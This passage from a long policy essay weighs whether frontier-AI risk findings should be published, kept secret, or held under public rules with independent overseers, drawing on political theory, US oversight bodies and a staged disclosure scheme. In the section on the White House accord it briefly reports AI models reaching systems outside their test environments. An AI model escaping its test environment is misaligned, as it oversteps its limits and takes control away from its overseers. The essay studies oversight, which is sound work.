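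The government has supplied more evidence for this argument than for any other. Its order offers "confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual property protection" to developers who let officials see a model early. The government also cited the protection of confidential business information when it refused Protect Democracy's request. Advice from the law firm Ropes & Gray shows why lawyers care about these terms. The firm told clients that a court might later demand the vulnerability data they had shared, and that they should check whether the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information would protect them.

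The labs' reports on encryption fit the argument well, since the companies came forward and the government used what they told it to warn everyone else. But the companies may well have reported without any promise of confidentiality, because their own systems depended on the same mathematics. Confidentiality also didn't shield them from the consequences of reporting. After disclosing its progress, each company reportedly received a request to pause, which might make another developer hesitate to report.

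The NSA is also considering a requirement that it get a first look at any significant code-breaking finding, according to Geo News. If reporting became compulsory, the government would no longer need to offer secrecy in exchange for cooperation, although it would still have to protect genuine trade secrets.

Confidentiality can justify withholding methods and results that a company supplied, and perhaps the fact that it submitted a particular unreleased model for testing. It is a poor reason to withhold results that officials got by testing a model already on sale, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. It cannot justify hiding the decision rule, because the government wrote the rule itself.

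### Secrets kept by an elected government

Citizens cannot vote on each secret without learning it, but they can elect representatives, who can pass laws that let officials classify information and refuse requests for records. Voters who dislike how officials use these powers can replace them. A citizen might reasonably prefer this arrangement, just as a patient's family may prefer that a hospital keep its drug cupboard locked. On this view, democracies have chosen secrecy about risk findings, and it does not need each chatbot user's permission as well.

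OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a narrower version of the argument in a podcast on December 6. He said that "who sees what when" in code-breaking research was a decision that "the government correctly has decided they get to make". He called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government has a strong interest in it, so his remark doesn't necessarily apply to findings about other risks, such as biological weapons.

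The argument depends on law and on voters, and both checks were weak in the encryption episode. A request to pause research is not a statute, and Reuters could not determine whether the NSA meant its proposed restrictions as formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. Voters can punish a government for misusing a power only if they know it has that power. VandeHei calls the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models "like a secret regulatory regime", though he also praises the cooperation over encryption as "smart, proactive thinking". Independent overseers who see the secrets could provide some of the missing accountability.

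Lawful delegation can justify keeping test results and methods secret, and occasionally the existence of a particular test. The general rule for decisions and the existence of the review system must be public, because otherwise citizens would not know what they had delegated.

### Why openness can make decisions worse

The arguments so far treat openness as good in itself but sometimes too dangerous. Some political theorists doubt that it is good in itself. In *Secret Government* (2021), Brian Kogelmann describes what he calls the pathologies of publicity. Most voters have little reason to study what officials do, because one vote almost never changes an election, while organised interests have strong reason to watch officials and can reward or punish them for what they do. Opening a decision to everyone can therefore give more power to the few who watch closely.

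This could plausibly happen with AI. If officials debated in public whether to hold back a model, its developer, the developer's investors and their lobbyists would follow the debate most closely. But the White House showed a draft of its framework to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic while keeping it from the public, so Kogelmann's worry about organised interests counts against that arrangement.

Simone Chambers's *Behind Closed Doors* (2004) examines how an audience changes the way people reason. Speakers who must justify themselves in public have to offer reasons that others could accept, which improves their arguments. A mass audience also tempts them to flatter, pander and avoid admitting mistakes. In private they can change their minds more easily, but they can also settle on reasons that serve only the people in the room. Chambers does not conclude that secrecy is better, and she wants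 closed discussions to include people who disagree and to face public criticism at some stage.

Officials in the encryption episode had to discuss frankly how soon an attack might become practical. The timing was quite uncertain, and a careless public guess could have started a panic. Even after the cautious warning they agreed on, Bitcoin plunged, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quoted an unnamed official's assurance that "people don't need to hoard food". Part of the confusion, though, came from what officials left out. Otto linked the NSA's warning to Anthropic's separate papers on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards, but the labs later said that the two were unrelated. A reader of Otto's article could have come to distrust the algorithms that the NSA wanted everyone to adopt.

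Kogelmann and Chambers give reasons to close the meetings at which officials argue about a test. Those meetings are separate from the four things that can be secret about the test itself. The reasons apply to keeping drafts, minutes and half-formed opinions secret. They are much weaker reasons for withholding a score that testers have already recorded, or a rule that officials have finished writing, such as the seven-page framework of July 31.

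## The case for publishing risk findings

People who want risk findings published start from the presumption that anyone with power over others should be able to explain openly how they use it. Philosophers call this the publicity principle. Some versions of it support much more disclosure than others.

### Versions of the publicity principle

In his 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*, Immanuel Kant wrote that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if the maxim, or rule, behind them is "incompatible with publicity". One of his examples is a large state that plans to annex a small neighbour whose land divides the larger state's territory. If the large state announced this policy, the small states would unite against it, and Kant took that as a sign that the policy was unjust.

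Officials could try the same thought experiment with AI. If they announced "we give our donors new models first", the outcry would end the practice. But they could announce "we hide the details of an attack until defenders have had time to make repairs", because most people would agree. Kant's test therefore allows some secrets. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains, it applies to the rule, not to each action under it. Police can say that they carry out surprise raids without giving the date of the next one.

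The encyclopedia article also describes some weaknesses in Kant's test. The result depends on how broadly officials word the rule. "We hide this model's score" might fail where "we hide whatever would endanger the country" would pass, and Kant never said which wording to use. Publicity can also ruin a just plan, such as a police raid. The philosopher David Luban suggests that this should count against a plan only if the people who would frustrate it have at least partly justified grounds for doing so. On his version, a secret may be unjust if citizens would rightly object to what it hides, but not merely because criminals would exploit its publication.

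Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, took nearly the opposite view from Kant. He thought it could be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly, and that this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret. Defenders of secret risk findings don't have to keep the policy of secrecy itself secret. The White House published its order for a classified process, so citizens can at least argue about whether the process should exist.

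John Rawls made publicity a condition of a just society in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Citizens of such a society know which principles govern them and that their institutions generally follow those principles. Hooker's *Publicity in morality* (2010) discusses the same requirement in ethics and describes moral rules that people can openly acknowledge, teach and use to justify their behaviour to others. Rawls's condition covers the rule for approving a frontier model. It covers test results less directly, because citizens need some evidence that officials follow the rule but may not need every score.

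In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue that officials should make public both the reasons for their decisions and the information people need to assess those reasons. If officials hold back a model because of its score on a hacking test, that information includes the score. Gutmann and Thompson allow exceptions when officials can defend the secrecy itself in public. Supporters of keeping findings secret under public rules have taken up this idea.

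In *Secrets* (1982), Sissela Bok argues that people with power over others have to justify what they conceal, whereas a private person needs no excuse for locking a diary. She also warns that secrecy can damage the judgement of the people who keep the secrets, because outsiders cannot correct them. For example, if an agency misreads a test and keeps the results secret, the mistake may go uncorrected.

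### The argument in four premises

Applied to frontier models, the argument runs like this:

1. Decisions about which frontier models people can use, and on what terms, affect people who are entitled to judge those decisions.
2. People cannot judge the decisions without the risk findings behind them.
3. Publishing the findings would do less harm than leaving people unable to judge.
4. No arrangement short of publication would serve them as well.

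Therefore governments and developers should publish their risk findings.

People's entitlement to judge is hard to deny when a government makes the decision, but less obvious when a company does. Kant was writing about public law, and a company that decides what to sell isn't exercising public authority. Supporters of disclosure therefore need a further reason to extend the entitlement to developers' decisions, and they usually point to the nature of a mass product.

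People also judge many technical decisions without seeing the evidence. Most airline passengers have never read a crash investigation and rely on the record of the airline and the regulator. But a regulator has a record to rely on only if somebody outside it can compare its decisions with the evidence. This is a good case for letting some outsiders see the findings, and a weaker one for publishing them.

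The premise that publication does less harm than secrecy is false for a working attack on encryption that defenders have not yet patched, but much more plausible for a score such as the number of steps a model completed in AISI's simulated break-in. The argument therefore can't support publishing everything, and few of its supporters ask for that.

The last premise is the most doubtful, because independent overseers who can see the findings might judge the decisions on everyone's behalf. To reject that solution, supporters of publication have to show that such overseers would be captured, ignored or too few. In the United States, they can point out that nobody has appointed any.

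### Why a mass product might be different

Millions of people decide every day whether to use a chatbot. Others have little choice, because an employer or a school has chosen for them. (Whether any of these people can consent to risks they don't know about is a separate question.)

Markets also work badly when buyers can't see a product's faults. Suppose one developer spends heavily on safeguards and another doesn't. If buyers can't tell the two products apart, the careful developer can't charge more for its product and has less reason to keep spending. The careless developer profits for as long as it stays quiet about its product's faults, whereas nobody profits in this way when a government keeps a bomb design secret.

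This argument works best for faults that hurt the buyer. Dangerous-capability tests mostly concern harm to other people, and a customer who wants help with network security may prefer the model that is best at breaking in. Sellers don't always profit from silence either. Anthropic itself announced Mythos's hacking abilities in April 2026, and a frightening result can serve as an advertisement. So buyers' choices alone would not make frontier models safe for everyone else, and disclosure would have to work mainly through politics and the law.

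Buyers do have one selfish reason to care about such findings: the government may take a dangerous model away. Arthur Rothrock runs Legion, a small company that builds AI software for lawyers. His sworn statement for Protect Democracy's lawsuit, *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (Rothrock, 2026), describes losing Fable 5 in the middle of four large projects. The government's directive gave customers no way to ask for the model back. Rothrock now has to decide whether to move engineers from product development to backup systems, without knowing what would trigger another suspension.

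### What the advocates of disclosure want

The main American critics of the secrecy agree that the government should disclose more, but they want different things disclosed.

Protect Democracy wants the federal AI standards released soon, in part because legislators in California, for example, faced votes on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) argues that the June order makes only the benchmarking method classified and nowhere suggests that the framework should be secret. Allen, writing for the group, says frontier models should undergo rigorous tests. The memorandum cites a 2006 case over records on the legal justification for warrantless wiretapping, in which a court ordered faster processing so that the records could inform congressional hearings. Such an order can speed up an agency's processing,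 but the agency can still claim exemptions, as the government did in October.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress wants Congress to pass a law requiring disclosure whenever a president temporarily restricts a dangerous model. The law would also let the courts review the restriction and perhaps let Congress override it. Conner accepts that a president may need the power to impose such restrictions, and that the action against Mythos may even have been legitimate. The public would then know that the government had restricted a model, but the test results might still be secret, depending on how Congress wrote the law.

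The libertarian Cato Institute opposes both hidden licensing and formal approval of AI models, but argues that under a formal system the government would at least have to publish its reasoning and allow criticism and appeals. After the June suspensions, Cato complained that "no one knows what made them too dangerous to release". It also criticised the government for relying on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert evaluation. Of these groups, Cato comes closest to asking for the findings themselves, though it would prefer the government to have much less power to act on them.

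The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) focuses more on control than on disclosure. It covers who in government will do the testing, who has the final say on whether a model is safe, and who else might influence the decision. One of the testing agencies had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. Publishing the results might help outsiders notice if the testing got worse, but it wouldn't replace those people. The Brennan Center suggests that Congress could create an independent testing authority.

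The left-right coalition that wrote to the White House in September also focused on the framework, which "must be public" according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Rocco counts 28 organisations in the coalition. The Next Web reports the coalition's argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs, because the White House had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its preview. Some senators had raised a different commercial concern in August, when the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) warned that customers might turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" process could suddenly cut off access to American ones.

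Almost none of these demands are for test scores. *Declaration of Justin Hendrix in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (Hendrix, 2026) describes two writers who came closer to demanding them in Tech Policy Press, the nonprofit news site Hendrix edits. Merve Hickok pointed out that many security professionals at companies running critical infrastructure would not know how the models had scored, even though they must defend against those models. Jake Taylor, who Hendrix says was responsible for establishing CAISI, called for public, standardised testing tools, arguing that the value of trusted, independent standards outweighs the risk of informing adversaries.

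### Favouritism that nobody could detect

If nobody outside the government knows the criteria for a decision, officials can favour their friends with little risk of exposure. Conner gives two hypothetical examples. Before an election, the administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to the latest models and refuse the Democratic National Committee the same access. The president could also hold back one company's model while letting a competitor in which his family has invested release its own.

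Officials had a similar opportunity in the real events of June. Hendrix says the government first restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 organisations, which it named in an unpublished annex. Legion was not among them, and Rothrock does not know whether its competitors were. The Brennan Center notes that some AI developers had made large donations to Trump or to projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation.

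None of this shows that favouritism occurred. Hendrix wanted to investigate whether access had favoured insiders or benefactors but could not get the basic facts, and he explicitly does not claim that it had. This strengthens the case for publishing, because outsiders cannot tell an honest review from a corrupt one. Secrecy also harms honest officials, who cannot prove that they were fair. Rothrock allows that the withheld records may show even-handed criteria, and says that if so, disclosure would do the government little harm.

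In February the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a contract dispute. Because the designation was public, Anthropic could challenge it, and a federal judge concluded that it was an unconstitutional abuse of power. A company that the government quietly leaves off a list of trusted partners may never learn that there is a decision to challenge.

Outsiders could not detect favouritism without knowing the names of the trusted partners and the criteria for choosing them. Publishing the names would reveal some of the developers' customers, and thieves might learn which organisations have a powerful hacking tool. Officials could reduce that danger by waiting to publish the names until after the model's general release, when early access no longer matters.

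The findings also matter because a government can show favouritism by treating similar models differently. Rothrock says the ability that reportedly worried the government in Fable 5 was also available in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government left alone. The government may have had a good reason, such as a difference in how well the two models' safeguards worked, but outsiders would need comparable test results for both models to find out.

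### Reports that few citizens will read

Most citizens will never read a technical report, so supporters of publication rely on journalists, researchers and rival companies to read it for them. Rivals have an incentive to look for mistakes in a competitor's safety claims, and researchers can try to repeat the tests.

According to Hendrix, reporters who can't read the framework can't compare officials' statements with its text. They have to rely on officials' descriptions and on anonymous sources, who may have promised the government confidentiality. Hendrix's site had covered classified programmes before, but never an unclassified set of rules whose details only a few private parties could see.

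Journalists have a professional interest in getting documents, so one would expect an editor to say this. Rivals read selectively. Studies of disclosure can test whether such readers change what the public believes or what companies do.

### Whether publishing the rule would be enough

A stronger objection is that the government could publish its rule and keep the findings secret. This would give Protect Democracy most of what it wants and help customers too. Rothrock says a business can plan around strict rules as long as it can see them. Publishing the rule would also end what he calls a two-tier market, in which some companies know the rules and others don't. The AI Now Institute, a research group, lists Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among those that would see the rules.

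How much the public would learn from the rule depends on how precise it is. According to press reports cited in Protect Democracy's memorandum, the framework covers closed-source models with advanced abilities that could pose a risk to national security, but apparently doesn't define "advanced" or "risk" clearly. If the reports are right, someone who read only the rule could not predict which models the government would hold back. The government would be setting the actual standard through its decisions, and people could learn that standard only by seeing which findings led to which results.

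Courts have the same problem with vague statutes and deal with it by publishing reasoned judgments. A judge who has heard secret evidence can sometimes publish a judgment with parts blacked out. Officials could similarly publish a short account of each decision about a model, with the overall result and the reason for the restriction but without the test questions or any method of attack.

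## The case for secret findings under public rules and independent overseers

Supporters of the third position, secrecy under public rules and independent overseers, accept that publishing some findings is dangerous. They object to letting the official or company that holds a finding be the only judge of the danger.

### Debating in the open what to keep closed

In *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999) describes a conflict within democracy. Citizens cannot judge a policy, or hold officials to account for it, if they know nothing about it, yet some policies that citizens would support stop working once the details are public.

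Thompson considers two partial remedies. Officials can disclose a secret later, or disclose the general policy and withhold the details. Both help, but somebody still has to decide how long to wait and which details to withhold, and officials who decide that in private can hide almost anything. He concludes that a secret is acceptable only if citizens and their representatives can openly debate the decision to keep it. This open debate about the rules of secrecy, while the secrets stay closed, is called second-order publicity.

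The American witness protection programme is a good example of secrecy under public rules and independent oversight. Congress passed the law behind it in 1970, and anyone can look up the criteria for admission and who decides. The witnesses' new names and addresses stay secret because a leak could get someone killed. The Justice Department's inspector general, who is outside the programme, also checks it. In 2013 the inspector general published a summary of a closed review, which found that the department had not given some suspected terrorists' new names to the officials who kept the terrorist watchlist, so people on the no-fly list could board planes under their new names. The public learned of this serious failure without any witness losing protection.

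Thompson asks for more than Kant did, since an official can apply Kant's test alone but can't hold a debate alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Luban suggests that officials are most likely to write policies that could survive publicity if they expect those policies to actually become public.

By Thompson's standard, the White House did badly with its unpublished framework and fairly well with its classified benchmarks, which it announced in a public order, although Congress never voted on them. The coalition that wrote to President Trump in September effectively asked for second-order publicity. In its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, it called on the government to release the framework and develop it transparently.

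### Five questions about the American review

Second-order publicity is easier to demand than to measure. Michelle De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, offers a usable checklist. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that the government may reasonably review frontier models before release and classify some technical details. But a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer five questions about the review. The published text of Executive Order 14409 answers none of them fully:

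| Question | What the order provides | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model "covered"? | Advanced cyber abilities, as judged by the NSA director after consulting other officials. No public threshold or standard of evidence. | Partly |
| How long can a review last? | Government access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners. No rule on extensions or on what happens when time runs out. | Partly |
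| Who gets early access? | Partners whom developers and the government choose together, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. No criteria for choosing between applicants. | Partly |
| How can a developer appeal? | No procedure. | No |
| What will the public be told? | No requirement to tell the public anything. | No |

The White House order left the details of the framework to the agencies, so the seven pages that the government is withholding may contain better answers. The order also includes a clause denying that it creates any legally enforceable rights, but that clause is routine in executive orders and doesn't prove that officials meant to rule out appeals.

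On the first question, De Mooy points to export controls. For decades the US government has published thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, so that companies can work out their obligations, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials could similarly publish a rough screen for AI models, such as the amount of computing used in training. An earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the EU uses 10²⁵. A developer knows before training begins how much computing a model will use, but it can also design the model to stay just under the threshold, or add dangerous abilities after training with very little extra computing. De Mooy would therefore use the threshold only as a screen, together with tests for dangerous abilities and checks for later changes to the model.

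The limited release of GPT-5.6 showed why the second question matters. It lasted about two weeks, and according to De Mooy nobody had defined when the period began or what would justify an extension. De Mooy wants a maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. An understaffed agency could run out of time and let a harmful model through, but officials would still have their emergency powers, and a deadline would force them to use those powers openly.

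The order gives a few hints about access, naming rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that might receive covered models. De Mooy warns that without published criteria, researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate for access.

For appeals, De Mooy wants developers to receive a written explanation, with narrow redactions, and a hearing before a different authority. The public would get yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, as well as prompt notice of any restriction. Only specific technical findings would stay classified. Officials who failed to report would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end the programme unless legislators renewed it.

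The government could answer all five questions perfectly and still misread its own tests, and someone with access to the scores would have to catch the error.

### The record of the existing overseers

CAISI can't do this job, because it runs tests itself and its independence from the White House is in doubt. The United States has several other kinds of overseer, with mixed records.

The Senate and the House set up permanent intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977. Their members can read classified material and demand more. The Senate committee's study of CIA detention and interrogation drew on more than six million pages of agency records. In December 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages, which concluded that the CIA had repeatedly misled Congress and the White House. But President Obama had ended the programme almost six years earlier. CIA employees had also searched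 computers that the committee's staff were using for the study.

Access also does little good if members can't understand what they see. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the committee's vice chairman, received a briefing on a secret surveillance programme. In a handwritten letter, he told Vice President Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate the programme because he could not consult his staff. A senator looking at a model's scores on a hacking test would have the same trouble. Members who do understand a secret can't explain it to voters. Senator Ron Wyden warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned by the government's secret reading of a surveillance law, but they did not learn what he meant until Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013.

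The June order does not require anyone to brief Congress about the benchmarks. An older law requires intelligence agencies to keep the two committees informed of their intelligence activities, but officials could argue that scoring a commercial chatbot isn't one. Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate committee, welcomed the order but complained to Newsday that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Voters can judge that complaint because the order is public, but they could not judge a complaint about a secret score.

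Inspectors general work inside departments but report to both Congress and the department's head. They often have the time and expertise that legislators lack. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to a secret court to wiretap a former Trump campaign adviser, and published the findings at length. But inspectors general depend on the government they inspect. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. The heads of the three departments responsible for the classified benchmarking can also block an inspector general's investigation on national security grounds, although Congress has to be notified.

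Outside experts with security clearances can be more independent. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal body, reported publicly that it had found no case in which the NSA's bulk collection of phone records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the next year. In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it with too few members to act. Cleared auditors of AI models would also need more time than the few days developers have usually given outside testers.

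Whistleblowers can reveal what other overseers have missed, but they take a large personal risk. Thomas Drake, an NSA executive, raised concerns about a surveillance programme through official channels before he spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010, then dropped those charges when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. For employees of AI companies, the risk can be financial. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose vested shares for criticising the company.

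### A public safety board for secret weapons sites

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is probably the closest working model for the third position. It oversees safety at the sites where Energy Department contractors make and maintain nuclear weapons. Much of what happens there is classified, and for decades the department judged the safety of its own sites. Congress created the board in 1988 to give the public an independent check.

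The board's five members must be experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to one party. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. The staff hold security clearances, and some work permanently at the main sites. The board can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but it can't order the department to do anything. It sends recommendations to the energy secretary and publishes them, except for any classified content. The secretary must publicly accept or reject each one and produce a plan for carrying out those accepted.

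In October 2009 the board issued a recommendation about the plutonium building at Los Alamos, where workers make the cores of nuclear warheads. It warned that an earthquake followed by a fire could expose people outside the site to more than 100 times the radiation dose in the department's guideline. The department accepted the recommendation. Los Alamos reduced the amount of plutonium on the building's main working floor, cleared out material that could burn and strengthened the structure. People living nearby could read both the estimate and the guideline, neither of which revealed anything about warhead design.

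The board cannot give orders, and it has survived largely because legislators could see what they would lose without it. In 2017 its own chairman privately proposed abolishing it. The next year the department issued an order that narrowed the board's access to information, and the board objected that this conflicted with its founding law. Congress amended the law in December 2019 to protect that access.

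A similar board for AI could place cleared staff in the NSA's review and at the developers. It could announce that a model's safeguards were too weak without publishing the tests that exposed the weakness, and the responsible official would have to reply. But developers replace their models far more quickly than a plutonium building changes, and the repairs at Los Alamos took years. A public warning about weak safeguards could also show criminals which model to target, whereas a warning that a building would not survive an earthquake doesn't help anyone cause one.

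### Who checks the overseers

The political theorist Rahul Sagar doubts that arrangements like these can show whether a government is abusing secrecy. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) he accepts that governments need secrets, but argues that overseers in Congress and the courts mostly see what the executive shows them and often lack the expertise to question it. If they are given more access, they might leak what they learn for political advantage or stay quiet about it to avoid blame. The public can't see what they saw, so it can't tell a diligent overseer from a lazy or captured one, and it would have the same trouble judging anyone appointed to watch the overseers.

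If Sagar is right, second-order publicity gives citizens a good rule but no way to know whether officials follow it. He concludes that unauthorised leaks remain an important check, but he is uneasy about them, since leakers and journalists also choose what to reveal and may have motives the public can't examine.

Defenders of oversight can reply that an overseer does not have to depend on the executive's briefings. The nuclear safety board, for example, has its own people on site. The reply is even stronger for AI, because an overseer can run its own tests on a model already on sale and compare the results with the government's. The overseer would still need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards removed.

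Delayed publication is another answer to Sagar. If officials had to release a finding after a fixed time, the public could eventually see whether the overseers had done their job. The usual American rule is to declassify most historically valuable records after 25 years, which is far too slow for this purpose. Most frontier models are out of date within a year or two, so many scores could come out much sooner. But instructions for making a biological weapon would have to stay secret, because they don't become safe with age.

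It also helps to choose overseers who disagree with one another. Members of an opposition party have a reason to expose failures that the president's party would ignore, although including them strengthens Sagar's worry about partisan leaks. Overseers can also earn trust by sometimes criticising the government in public, as the privacy board did over phone records. An overseer that never finds fault deserves some suspicion, though public criticism doesn't prove that overseers report everything they should.

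Political authority is supposed to be "content-independent", meaning that people have a reason to obey a law because of who made it, whether or not they like what it requires. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy*, an essay that revisits Thompson's defence of secrecy, examines whether secret uses of power can count as democratic authority in this sense. A developer might accept an order to delay a model without seeing the evidence, much as drivers obey speed limits without reading the accident studies. But the developer would at least need to know that somebody with lawful power had given the order, and in June even that was disputed.

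### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The newest American attempt at oversight relies on the companies. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after several incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached systems outside their test environments. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have four layers of oversight: internal controls that monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical risks; an internal team that checks the controls; an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work; and an independent board committee that receives all the reports.

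The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. It originally had no deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that on December 3 the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to aim for a board committee meeting by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

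The auditors' reports go to the companies' own boards, and nothing in these reported terms requires a company to publish them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the aim was to give "the American people and our customers confidence" in the technology, as quoted in IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026). But a company could publish a favourable report and withhold an unfavourable one, and customers who knew this would have little reason to feel confident.

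The auditors' independence is also uncertain. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could help design a company's safeguards and then assess them, or agree to leave the worst risks out of the assessment. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but the accord does leave these terms undefined. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that the companies can decide the scope of their own oversight.

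Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, so payment alone doesn't make an audit worthless. But American law requires listed companies to publish the auditor's opinion on their accounts, and since 2002 a separate board has inspected the auditors. The accord has no equivalent of either.

Congress could turn the accord's measures into law, and the accord itself says this may eventually make sense. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) had already made a similar point about the June order in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. She considered the order a workable basis for regulation except that it was not mandatory.

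The most ambitious proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis of OpenAI's plan for federal rules, attributes the bipartisan draft to Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. *The Great American AI Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) is dated June 2, the day Trump signed his order, and was then a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. According to De Mooy, it would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. It would also use the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a developer might avoid the rules by building a dangerous model with less computing.

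The AI Incident Reporting Act, still a bill when De Mooy wrote in August, is narrower. It would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious AI incident. Legislators would no longer have to know what to ask for, but they would hear about a dangerous model only after an incident.

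## How much of a finding can be published without helping attackers

Few people on either side of the debate over secrecy want working attacks published or think a one-word risk rating endangers anyone. The main factual dispute is over how much an attacker could use from information that is more detailed than a rating but falls short of a working attack.

### Six levels of disclosure

A developer or a government can publish a finding in stages, from the fact that a test took place to the dangerous material itself. A regulator often sees more than the public does, so the regulator column in this table covers what a regulator gains from the information being public.

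| Level | A citizen gains | A regulator gains | An attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | A reason to ask for the result | Public pressure on developers that skip tests | Almost nothing |
| The outcome category | A rough warning | A public reason for acting | A hint about which models to try |
| The threshold crossed and the safeguards added | A way to check whether the developer followed its own rule | Outside criticism of weak rules | Some idea of the obstacles |
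| Scores against a human baseline | Evidence of how serious the danger is | Comparisons between developers | A ranking of models |
| The method | Experts who can spot a bad test | Other testers who can repeat the work | Possibly, ways to get more out of the model |
| The test questions and harmful outputs | Very little | A complete outside check | Instructions |

In an invented example, a company gives its model, Larch, 100 questions about fixing failed biology experiments. It also asks 60 volunteers with no biology training to plan a harmless laboratory procedure, half with Larch and half with only the internet.

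If the company announces only that it tested Larch for help with biological weapons, citizens can ask what it found. If it adds that the result was "elevated", they know there is some danger but not how much, because the company chose the label. The company could also disclose that Larch crossed a threshold set in advance, 15 points above human experts' score, and that it therefore added a filter and gave the unfiltered version only to vetted laboratories. Citizens could then debate whether 15 points is the right threshold.

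With the scores, people can argue about the danger itself. Larch answered 62 questions correctly, while the experts averaged 40. Of the 30 novices who used Larch, 18 wrote a workable plan, compared with 9 of the 30 who had only the internet, so Larch seems to have doubled their chances.

Readers need to know the method to judge how far to trust these numbers. With such small groups, the true improvement could plausibly be from about 6 to 54 percentage points. If Larch could search the internet while the experts worked from memory, the comparison of 62 with 40 was unfair to the experts. Nobody could use these facts to make a weapon, but the method may also include the prompts and extra tools that testers used to get the best results from Larch, and an attacker could copy those. The questions and Larch's unfiltered answers would help an attacker even more.

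Withholding a result can also reveal it. If the company usually publishes an outcome category and one day doesn't, people will guess that the news is bad. The company can avoid this by committing to publish the category every time.

### Where developers draw the line

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has proposed a similar scale for biology tests. Its *Issue Brief* would make public the general method, the model's accuracy, the overall risk level before and after safeguards, and the study's limitations. Only trusted researchers, governments and other developers would see a full account of how an attack might unfold. Specific weaknesses in a model would go only to people who can act on them, until the developer fixes them or a set period, such as 12 months, has passed.

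Under this scheme, almost everything about Larch would normally be public except the prompts, tools, questions and answers. Developers have commercial reasons to prefer secrecy, so their willingness to publish this much has some significance. The experts disagreed about whether to publish the techniques that testers use to improve a model's performance. Many wanted to, but the forum put the techniques in the middle tier and suggested that testers might publish details such as how many hours they had spent.

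The scheme also allows less disclosure when the result is bad. Some experts wanted more disclosure behind a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, while researchers who find that a model has crossed a threshold might publish little more than its risk level. This is sensible if the details are dangerous, but the public would get weaker evidence about the riskier models.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

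In 2025 researchers from four organisations, including the Center for AI Safety and the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio, published results from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of very hard questions about fixing laboratory problems that they wrote with virologists. According to TIME, virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%.

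The researchers published these scores but did not post the full set of questions online. They had also kept explicitly hazardous material out of the test, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer model's results. Testers who leave out such material have less to withhold later, but they learn less about whether a model would help with the most dangerous steps.

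Other researchers could build on the test. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models on eight biology tests. The top score on the virology questions that need no images rose more than fourfold in under three years. Citizens and legislators could follow this trend without seeing any of the questions.

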